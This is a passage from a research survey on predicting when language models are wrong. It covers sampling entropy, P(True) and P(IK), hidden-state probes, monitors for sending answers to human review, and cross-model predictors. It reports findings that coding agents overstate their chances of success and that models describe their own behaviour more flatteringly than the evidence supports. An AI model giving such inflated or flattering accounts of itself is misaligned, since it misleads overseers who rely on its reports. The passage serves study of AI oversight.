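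A high AUROC can also be misleading, because the confidence score may only reflect how hard the questions look. Pishehvar and colleagues computed semantic entropy from a small model's answers to artificial arithmetic problems and got AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple rule that counted digits and operations, without using any model, got 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy from Gemma-3 1B did have an advantage, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.647 for token probability and 0.649 for the number of steps in the official solution.

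In a test on GSM8K, the problems with the highest entropy scores went to a model 12 times as large. The small model alone got 37.2% of all problems right, and the large one 48.4%. Passing on the 56% of problems with the highest entropy raised accuracy to 52.8%, above the large model's, because the small model kept some problems that only it solved. Passing on the same number of problems at random gave 43.5%. But the small model drew ten samples for every problem, so the combined system used about 39% more compute than the large model alone, assuming compute is proportional to model size. Entropy computed from five samples ranked the errors almost as well as entropy from ten, while three samples did clearly worse.

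This cost matters less when the alternative is human review. Four extra answers from a small model cost far less than several minutes of a reviewer's time, so even a modest improvement in ranking could justify them. The delay may still matter if each answer takes minutes.

### Errors the model repeats

All the sampling methods assume that a model's wrong answers vary. If the model learned a false date from its training data, it may give that date in all ten samples. Agreement is then 1, entropy is 0, and the system accepts the answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, but caution that it does not help with systematic ones.

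Such errors are common on some questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports datasets in which nearly half of the answers that a model repeated in every sample were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, which models often repeat.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each wrong answer with 15 further samples and called the error self-consistent if they all had the same meaning. On two sets of factual questions and four models, semantic entropy distinguished other errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54. Results below 0.5 are expected because self-consistent errors have zero entropy, which makes them look safer than correct answers whose samples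 disagree.

Larger models may not solve this problem. In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues in stronger models, sampling will miss a growing share of their errors. The largest models tested date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's leading models.

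Repeated errors also limit how far an entropy threshold can reduce the error rate. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and 60 of those answers are wrong. All 600 have the same entropy, so no threshold can separate the 60 from the rest. Even if the system sends the other 400 questions to review, the error rate on the answered questions is still 10%. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a limit for the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral on biomedical questions. Entropy scores could not bring its error rate down to 15% unless the system withheld nearly all the answers.

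They chose each threshold by its observed error rate, without a confidence bound, and for strict targets the error rate on new questions was well above the target. A confidence bound would have guarded against this, since repeated errors in the calibration set count like any others. But a bound can't separate errors from correct answers, so the procedure would have found no acceptable threshold, as usually happened with Vicuna on the commonsense questions.

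Lowering the error floor requires evidence other than the model's agreement with itself. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combined entropy with a probe trained on graded answers, which lowered the error rate in most of their tests. Tan and colleagues used a second model, because different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on the second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

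## Self-knowledge: language models estimating their own success

If a model makes the same error in every sample, comparing the samples can't reveal it, but the model may contain other evidence of the error. Advocates of self-knowledge argue that a language model has usable information about its own limits, even when its answer sounds certain. Developers can try to extract this information by questioning the model or reading its internal activations.

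### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two scores that researchers still use. P(True) is a post-answer score, the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a pre-answer score, the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone.

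P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct, and it needs no training. Suppose the model names James Monroe as the third US president. A new prompt repeats the question, presents Monroe as a proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The scores became more accurate when the prompt also listed five answers sampled from the model, so that Monroe appeared alongside alternatives such as Jefferson. This helped more with short answers than with long ones such as computer programs. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores stayed close to 50%.

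The tests used models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Smaller models' answers were easier to judge than larger models' answers, whatever the size of the model judging them. Even so, when the largest model gave one of its own answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

P(IK) does need training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They added a small output layer that converts the activations at the question's last token into a probability p, then adjusted the whole model to minimise a penalty, which for this question is

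−(20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p))

The penalty is lowest at p = 20/30, so the output approaches the share of attempts that succeed. This share is not quite the same as knowledge, because a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time when the question asks for any composite number from 1 to 100.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the 52-billion-parameter model. The second version was trained on the first four kinds of question, and neither was trained on the school mathematics problems.

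| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training P(IK) on trivia questions helped it predict success on other tasks, but much less than training on those tasks did, except in arithmetic. Its calibration on new tasks was often poor. Like an assessor, P(IK) therefore works best when trained on graded answers from the kind of case it will be used on.

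### Stated confidence

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". This requires no access to the model's activations or token probabilities, so anyone can do it with a commercial model. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.76 for token probabilities, and a lower calibration error (0.13 against 0.20).

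A model may also output "90%" simply because people often write that in similar contexts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a self-report as genuine only if it depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. To test this, Lindsey injected an activation pattern representing a concept, such as text in capitals, into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Self-reports can therefore depend on internal states, but the models usually failed this test, which did not involve confidence in an answer.

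Prompting alone may also be a poor way to get a model to decide whether to attempt a problem. Yang and colleagues found that small open models were unreliable at choosing between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger model until the models were trained to make that choice.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe doesn't require the model to report anything. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a typical way to build a probe:

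1. Run the model on the question and stop before it produces the first token of its answer.
2. Save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In the small model tested, this gives 29 lists of 2,048 numbers.
3. Give each question a label. To predict failure, let the model answer and record whether it was right.
4. For one layer at a time, compress the list to 16 numbers and fit a logistic regression.
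5. Train on four fifths of the questions and test on the rest, repeating until every question has been in a test set.

Training adjusts only the weights in the regression's weighted sum, so the language model and its answers stay the same.

Such simple probes can work well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. Where models replied "I don't know", the replies correlated strongly with the probe's score.

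Long reasoning makes success harder to predict with a probe, since much can happen between the question and the answer. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning effort, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.64 with a linear probe and 0.76 with a small neural network. The hidden state therefore contained information about success that the linear probe's weighted sum did not capture.

An accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to choose which answers to withhold, which raised accuracy on the remaining 70% by 4.2 percentage points. But Kirin's attempts to improve the answers themselves, such as by pushing the hidden states in the direction the probe associated with success, all failed.

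### The question's topic as a shortcut

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that a probe may predict errors without any information about what the model knows. Hidden states also reflect a question's topic and format, and a probe can rely on these, much as an assessor can rely on recognising which benchmark a question comes from. For example, a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than an open one. A faulty answer key can also create a pattern that a probe can use. One dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so it counts other correct answers as errors.

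Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 science questions right and 50 of 100 history questions. A probe that detects only the topic gives all the science questions one high score and all the history questions one low score. Its AUROC is 0.74 on the full set, counting ties as half, but 0.5 on the history questions alone. Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well information about the question alone predicts errors and subtracting this from the full result. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on such shortcuts.

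Researchers have tried several controls, the simplest of which is to remove a known shortcut. For the code probe, they subtracted from the hidden states whatever prompt length could predict linearly. This method works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Testing on new datasets, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did, guards against quirks of a single dataset, but a probe that detects general difficulty could also pass this test.

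Another control keeps the question the same but adds source material. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The topic had not changed, so the score must also reflect whether the model can find the answer.

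They also compared two models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so much of P(IK) probably reflects how hard a question is for both models. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that other models' hidden states predicted a model's weaknesses about as well as its own did, so a model's hidden states may not hold information about its weaknesses that other models' hidden states lack.

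Kirin's control is stricter because it compares two attempts at the same question. The probe read the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning on logic puzzles, and attempts that had already stated an answer by then were left out. When one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the probe scored the successful one higher 74% of the time. Topic and difficulty can't explain this result, because they are identical for both attempts.

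However, the same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the model. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the information was visible in the text. Across different questions, the model's token confidence and a few simple facts about the puzzle predicted success about as well as the probe.

### Whether confidence affects behaviour

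If confidence influences what a model does, the model should decline to answer more often when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first had to choose an answer to each question. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each choice and rescaled these probabilities, using other questions, to improve their calibration. They then asked the same questions again, adding an option to abstain.

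GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did. The researchers measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered correctly in 20 runs with the options in different orders. When they also included the question's content and how easily a search could find relevant text, the effect of confidence was still about ten times as large as that of any other factor.

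The fitted relationship is approximately

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 77) / 20))

where c is confidence in per cent. At 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. At 57% it abstained about 73% of the time, and at 97% about 27%, so the change is gradual.

The abstentions did little to remove errors. Accuracy rose from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those the model answered. If its answers did not change between rounds, it would have been wrong on about 40% of the questions it declined, barely more than the 36% in the whole set. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

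To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average hidden state for 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence answers, and added the difference while the model handled 500 other questions. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest shift towards high confidence reduced this rate to 7.0%, and the strongest shift towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

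They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because the probability of the abstain option is part of the measured shift and largely determines whether the model abstains. They also chose the 50 examples by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the added pattern may represent the choice to abstain as well as confidence.

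In the last experiment, GPT-4o was prompted to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. It abstained more often at higher thresholds, but it didn't apply them literally. At a confidence of c percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 1.8c − 97.6 percent. For example, with 80% confidence and a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time, even though its confidence was far above the threshold.

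Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for the rescaled probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The decision to abstain seems to depend on more than the probabilities of the answers.

### Detecting errors after answering

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it its own answers and asked whether each was correct. The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, it would reject about 93 answers per 1,000 questions, of which 78 would be wrong. Sending the rejected answers to a person would give a coverage of about 91% and reduce risk from 24.5% to about 18.4%. About 84% of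 the answers sent to reviewers would be errors, but most of the model's errors would never reach them.

The researchers then trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break immediately after the answer, which the model processes before the request to check the answer. For wrong answers, the probe predicted whether the model would accept or reject the answer with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of token probabilities and stated confidence. These figures measure how well each method predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right. They suggest that the model has largely evaluated its answer before it reaches the request.

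A second try raised Gemma's overall accuracy to 79.2%. The line-break probe predicted which changes to wrong answers would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance. An estimate of P(IK) did not account for the probe's advantage, so the probe was not simply detecting questions the model usually gets right.

To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original middle-layer hidden state at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability. Restoring it at the next token brought back none, although a probe could read similar information there. Information that a probe can read may therefore have no effect on behaviour. Removing the signal only at the line break had no effect, apparently because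 the last token of the answer carries the same signal.

### Forecasting success on long tasks

An agent that works through many steps has more chances to notice that something is going wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every action, such as opening a file or running a test. All the models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks by chance of success clearly better after the work than after the first action. Models trained to reason were no better than the others.

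Another of their experiments shows what overconfidence costs. A model could accept or decline contracts for short programming tasks, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. If its chance of success is p, its expected profit is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it should accept when p is above 0.5. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that expects to succeed 80% of the time on every contract accepts them all and earns nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

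The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After several contracts, with the earlier results still in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers and made a profit, although its ability to rank the tasks had not improved. GPT-4.1, with similar results in its prompt, still accepted too many offers and earned almost nothing.

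*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The table compares the average estimates with the actual results.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
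|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Estimates made during the work fell as it went on, and Claude's ended up too low, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise in earlier Claude models. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for signs of confusion. The drop in confidence was of little use for finding failures, because it was similar on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

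For single questions, scores computed after the answer are usually better than those computed before it. Here the estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. A finished program that looks plausible may mislead the agent that reviews it. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a technical setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing the finished code, which then failed.

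Asking the reviewing agent to search for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for successes and failures almost equally. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, whereas rescaling the original estimates reduced it to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which raised the AUROC to 0.57 and 0.64 respectively, but these gains could be due to chance.

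The three models are about a year old, and their successors may make better forecasts. But these models' AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.64, so a reviewer who checked the lowest-rated programs first would find failures only a little faster than one who checked programs at random, and rescaling the estimates would not change that.

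## Must the score be specific to one model?

If a model is barely better than chance at ranking cases by how likely it is to succeed, as the coding agents were, an organisation may lose little by using an outside predictor instead. The same predictor might also work for several models, which would let the organisation replace its model without building a new score.

Researchers disagree about whether one score can work for several models. Some argue that each model fails in its own way, so developers have to fit a score to the model whose failures it predicts. Best-Rowden and Jain attributed the difficulty of predicting face-match results partly to the peculiarities of individual matchers, and most assessors learn from the record of a single target model. Others argue that most failures occur on inputs that are hard for all models. For example, extreme compression ruins a face picture for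 every matcher, and few language models will have learned the birthplace of an obscure footballer.

### One predictor for eight models

Hanqi Xiao and colleagues argue for the second view in *Generalized Correctness Models* (ICML 2026). They first tested whether a model predicts its own results better than another model does. They graded the answers of Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 results to predict its own successes, and did the same for the other model's successes.

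When the predictor received only the question, Llama3-70B reached an accuracy of 77.6% and Qwen2.5-72B 78.2%, and neither had a noticeable advantage in predicting its own results. When the predictor also received the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama3-70B got 78.3% of MMLU right and Qwen2.5-72B 83.5%, so a program that always predicted success would be about as accurate as these predictors, or more accurate. Two predictors this close to the base rate could tie even if each model had private information about itself. AUROC would have been a better measure, since always predicting success would score only 0.5.

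In the main experiment, which does report AUROC, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each example contained the question, the target model's name and its answer, so the predictor gives a post-answer score. For comparison, they fine-tuned eight separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each on one target's graded answers. The predictor trained on all eight did better for every target, by an average of 2.22 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. The table gives its AUROC for three of the eight targets and for two models whose answers were not in its training data.

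| Target model | Predictor trained on this model only | One predictor trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The single predictor received as much training as the eight separate predictors combined, or eight times as much as each. The comparison therefore shows that a large record from other models can replace the target's own, as it did for Phi-3-mini, but not that each example from another model is as useful as one from the target.

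At a risk of 5%, the single predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a predictor trained for one model. Llama3-70B's confidence was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of 0.584.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the target's name from the training examples and reduced each answer to its letter, so that the wording couldn't reveal which model wrote it. The AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of the separate predictors. Knowing which model gave the answer therefore improved the predictions very little.

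Shared difficulty explains only part of this. When the predictors received only the question, the single predictor was 2 points more accurate than the separate ones. Adding the answer letter raised the single predictor's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 4 for the separate predictors. Much of what the single predictor learned was how to check an answer, regardless of which model gave it. Xiao and colleagues expect a smaller advantage where the predictor lacks knowledge of the subject, as would often happen when an 8-billion-parameter model checks one of today's leading models.

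### How agreement hides private information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, object that comparisons like these can miss private information. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions. They ran each question through every model and saved the hidden states from before the answer began. They trained probes on these hidden states to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. Both kinds of probe learn from the target's results, but a self-probe uses the target's own hidden states and an external probe uses another model's hidden states for the same question.

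On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Only Gemma-2-9B's self-probe did better on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states may simply represent questions better, since they were usually also the best external source for predicting the other models.

Any two models agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. Suppose two models, Alpha and Beta, each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, and each is the only one right on another 100. They agree on 80% of the questions, but would agree on only 58% if their successes were unrelated.

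Now take an external probe that detects perfectly whether Beta will succeed but has no other information about Alpha. It gives a high score to 600 of the 700 questions Alpha gets right and a low score to 200 of the 300 it gets wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for Alpha is

(600/700 + 200/300) / 2 = 0.76

Beta's private information thus passes for information about Alpha, and a self-probe that uses Alpha's private information may look no better.

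To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. Alpha succeeds on them exactly when Beta fails, so a retrained probe could learn to reverse Beta's signal.

On these disagreements, the self-probes did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. In mathematics, they had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the self-probe closes:

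gap closed = (self − external) / (1 − external)

The differences in AUROC are smaller. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model, Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe by 0.034 on TriviaQA and closed 6.8% of the gap. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the external probe. At the best layer, where the difference was 0.081, the self-probe reached about 0.56. The private information seems to be real, but it ranks these questions only slightly better than chance.

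The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the private information concerns what the model remembers. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training data, while the length of an algebra problem is the same for every model. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the first layers, became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This is consistent with the model retrieving the fact gradually.

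The result in mathematics may also arise because the probes use the hidden state before the model writes its solution, while a slip in the working may happen much later. Kirin's probe, which used the hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier given the prompt and the same tokens. But a language model fine-tuned on that text did about as well as the probe, so the predictive information may not be confined to the hidden states.

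Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns and ran only those words through the target model. On the factual datasets, probes on these reduced questions kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. Much of a self-probe's performance therefore comes from the subject of the question, which is available to any model.

Scoring only the disagreements handicaps the external probe. In the example, the probe that detects Beta's success would be wrong about all 200 disagreements. A gap between the probes on these cases is evidence that at least one of the models has information about itself, but it doesn't measure how many more failures a self-probe would catch. The full test sets are a better guide to that. In the follow-up, the self-probes' AUROCs on the full factual sets differed from those of the best external probes by −0.014 to +0.021.

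### Moving a probe to another model

An external probe still needs graded answers from its target model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid this requirement by training a probe on one model and using it unchanged on another. An ordinary probe can't be reused this way because the numbers in two models' hidden states mean different things, and the hidden states often differ in length.

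Their solution is to describe each new problem by its similarity to 300 fixed example problems, called anchors. They run the new problem and the anchors through a model and compute the angle between the new problem's activations u and each anchor's activations v:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

This produces 300 angles whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can also take another model's angles as input. The new model has to process the anchors, but nobody has to grade its answers.

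In one test, the probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether a model would get a mathematics problem right. The average AUROC over four models was 0.818 for probes trained on the target and 0.780 for the most transferable probe from another model. An ordinary probe trained on the target's own graded answers scored 0.779. Like the disagreement test, these results suggest that the signs of failure in mathematics are largely shared across models.

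The method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.785. The model's hidden states therefore contained the information, but in a form that the transferred probes couldn't use. The cause may be that GPT-OSS sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, but it also differs from the other models in other respects. An organisation that moved a probe to a new model would need some graded answers from that model to check whether the probe still worked.

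### How models describe their own behaviour

If models had rich knowledge of themselves, a model's description of itself should fit that model better than it fits others. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this for descriptions of behaviour. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objects, and asked the model to predict these rates. They used nine such evaluations and 12 model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

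Even when the models received the exact test items, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their measured rates. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28), and the average of what other models predicted about themselves did better (0.35). The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. When the models received only a description of the situation, they predicted a rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

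These findings concern rates of behaviour, so they don't show whether a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. One of the nine evaluations comes closer, because it measures accuracy in each exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For accuracy by subject, the share was only about 0.04, compared with as much as 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. Models thus find nearly the same subjects hard, though they may still miss different questions within a subject.

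Self-reports about a single answer may be more informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared each model's explanations of its own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger.

### Quality scores across matchers

Biometrics researchers have long tested scores on matchers other than those used to build them. Tabassi and Grother expect a general score only to rank samples correctly, because some matchers are better than others. NFIQ's scores worked with five fingerprint matchers, but the error-versus-discard curves were visibly spread out. A perfectly general score would give five identical curves. Matchers can also differ in how they handle the same defect, such as a rotated print, which is a serious problem for some and harmless to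 others.

NIST published weights for summarising the quality of a whole collection of prints, one for each NFIQ level, averaged over six leading matchers. Tabassi and Grother recommend these weights only for users who don't know which matcher will process the prints. They advise other users to calculate weights for their own matcher.

Face image quality scores also transfer fairly well between recognition networks. *SDD-FIQA* (2021) describes a quality score trained on labels from one recognition network. It outperformed all competing scores on three datasets when tested with two other networks. *Optimization-Based Improvement of Face Image Quality Assessment Techniques* (2023) tested scores on the network that supplied them and on different ones, and the results were broadly similar. The biggest difference was for FaceQAN, whose improved version did comparatively worse on other networks.

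There is also evidence for scores specific to one model. SER-FIQ, the method based on dropout, worked best when it used the deployed matcher's own network. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst, 2026) goes further with DQM-Face, a matcher that learns to estimate picture quality while it learns to recognise faces. Its quality score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, the rescaled length of the picture's embedding and the output of a small additional network.

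They call this score "inherently model-specific" and tested it only on DQM-Face's own embeddings. There it outperformed nine existing scores on all four datasets. The area under its error-versus-discard curve, up to a 30% discard, was 6% to 11% smaller than the best competitor's. Without tests on other matchers, we can't tell how much of this advantage comes from the fit to DQM-Face and how much from a better method.

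### Whether agreement explains both fields

Agreement between matchers may make general quality scores look better than they are, just as agreement between language models hid their private information. This is an inference, because the face and fingerprint tests described here did not separately score the pictures on which matchers disagree.

Some of the procedures favour failures that several models share. Tabassi and Grother built reference data from several matchers and discarded the prints on which the matchers disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues, by contrast, scored only the disagreements. NIST pools the false non-matches of 15 accurate face matchers, each from a different developer, so a picture that all 15 fail to match contributes 15 errors, while one that a single matcher fails to match contributes one. A score would therefore gain little in this test from predicting the failures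 peculiar to one matcher, even if it predicted them very well.

If agreement is the explanation, specific scores should have their largest advantage where matchers fail on different pictures. The results for DQM-Face don't quite fit this prediction. Its lead was largest, at 11%, on XQLFW, a dataset with severe differences in picture quality. Very bad pictures should be hard for every matcher, so a general score should have done nearly as well there.

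### A test on disagreements between leading models

A decisive experiment would compare specific and shared scores on inputs where today's leading models disagree. In the Alpha and Beta example, an ideal shared score could identify the 600 questions that both models get right, the 200 that both get wrong and the 200 on which they differ, but not which model fails on each of the last 200. With this score, a system using Alpha would have to send all 400 questions in the last two groups to review to let no error through, for a coverage of 60%. An ideal score specific to Alpha would send only its 300 errors, for a coverage of 70%. In this example, private information could add at most 10 percentage points of coverage at zero risk.

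That limit depends on how often leading models fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this for 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they took the combinations of attempts in which at least one model was wrong, and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected this share for chance:

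κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each wrong on 20% of inputs, independently, both are wrong on 11% of the inputs where at least one is wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer in half of those joint errors, the expected share of matching errors is 5.6%. An observed share of 19% would give a κ of 0.14. The average κ was about 0.17 for the fifth of model pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the fifth with the least similar, as measured by how well the texts compress together. Leading models may share even more of their errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

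None of these three studies tested reliability scores, and Ashuach and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. A new experiment should also use several attempts per question. If two identical copies of a model each solve a problem half the time, one will succeed and the other fail on half of their paired attempts, and no score computed before the answer could predict which copy will fail. Researchers should therefore select questions on which the models' success rates clearly differ, and report coverage at a fixed risk on the full set.

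Usually, only the developers of a commercial model can run this experiment with probes, because outsiders can't access the activations. Outsiders could run it with an assessor trained on several models' results, once with the target's name and once without. If removing the name clearly lowered the AUROC on the disagreements, that would support model-specific scores.

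## Should the model or an outside threshold decide when to hand over?

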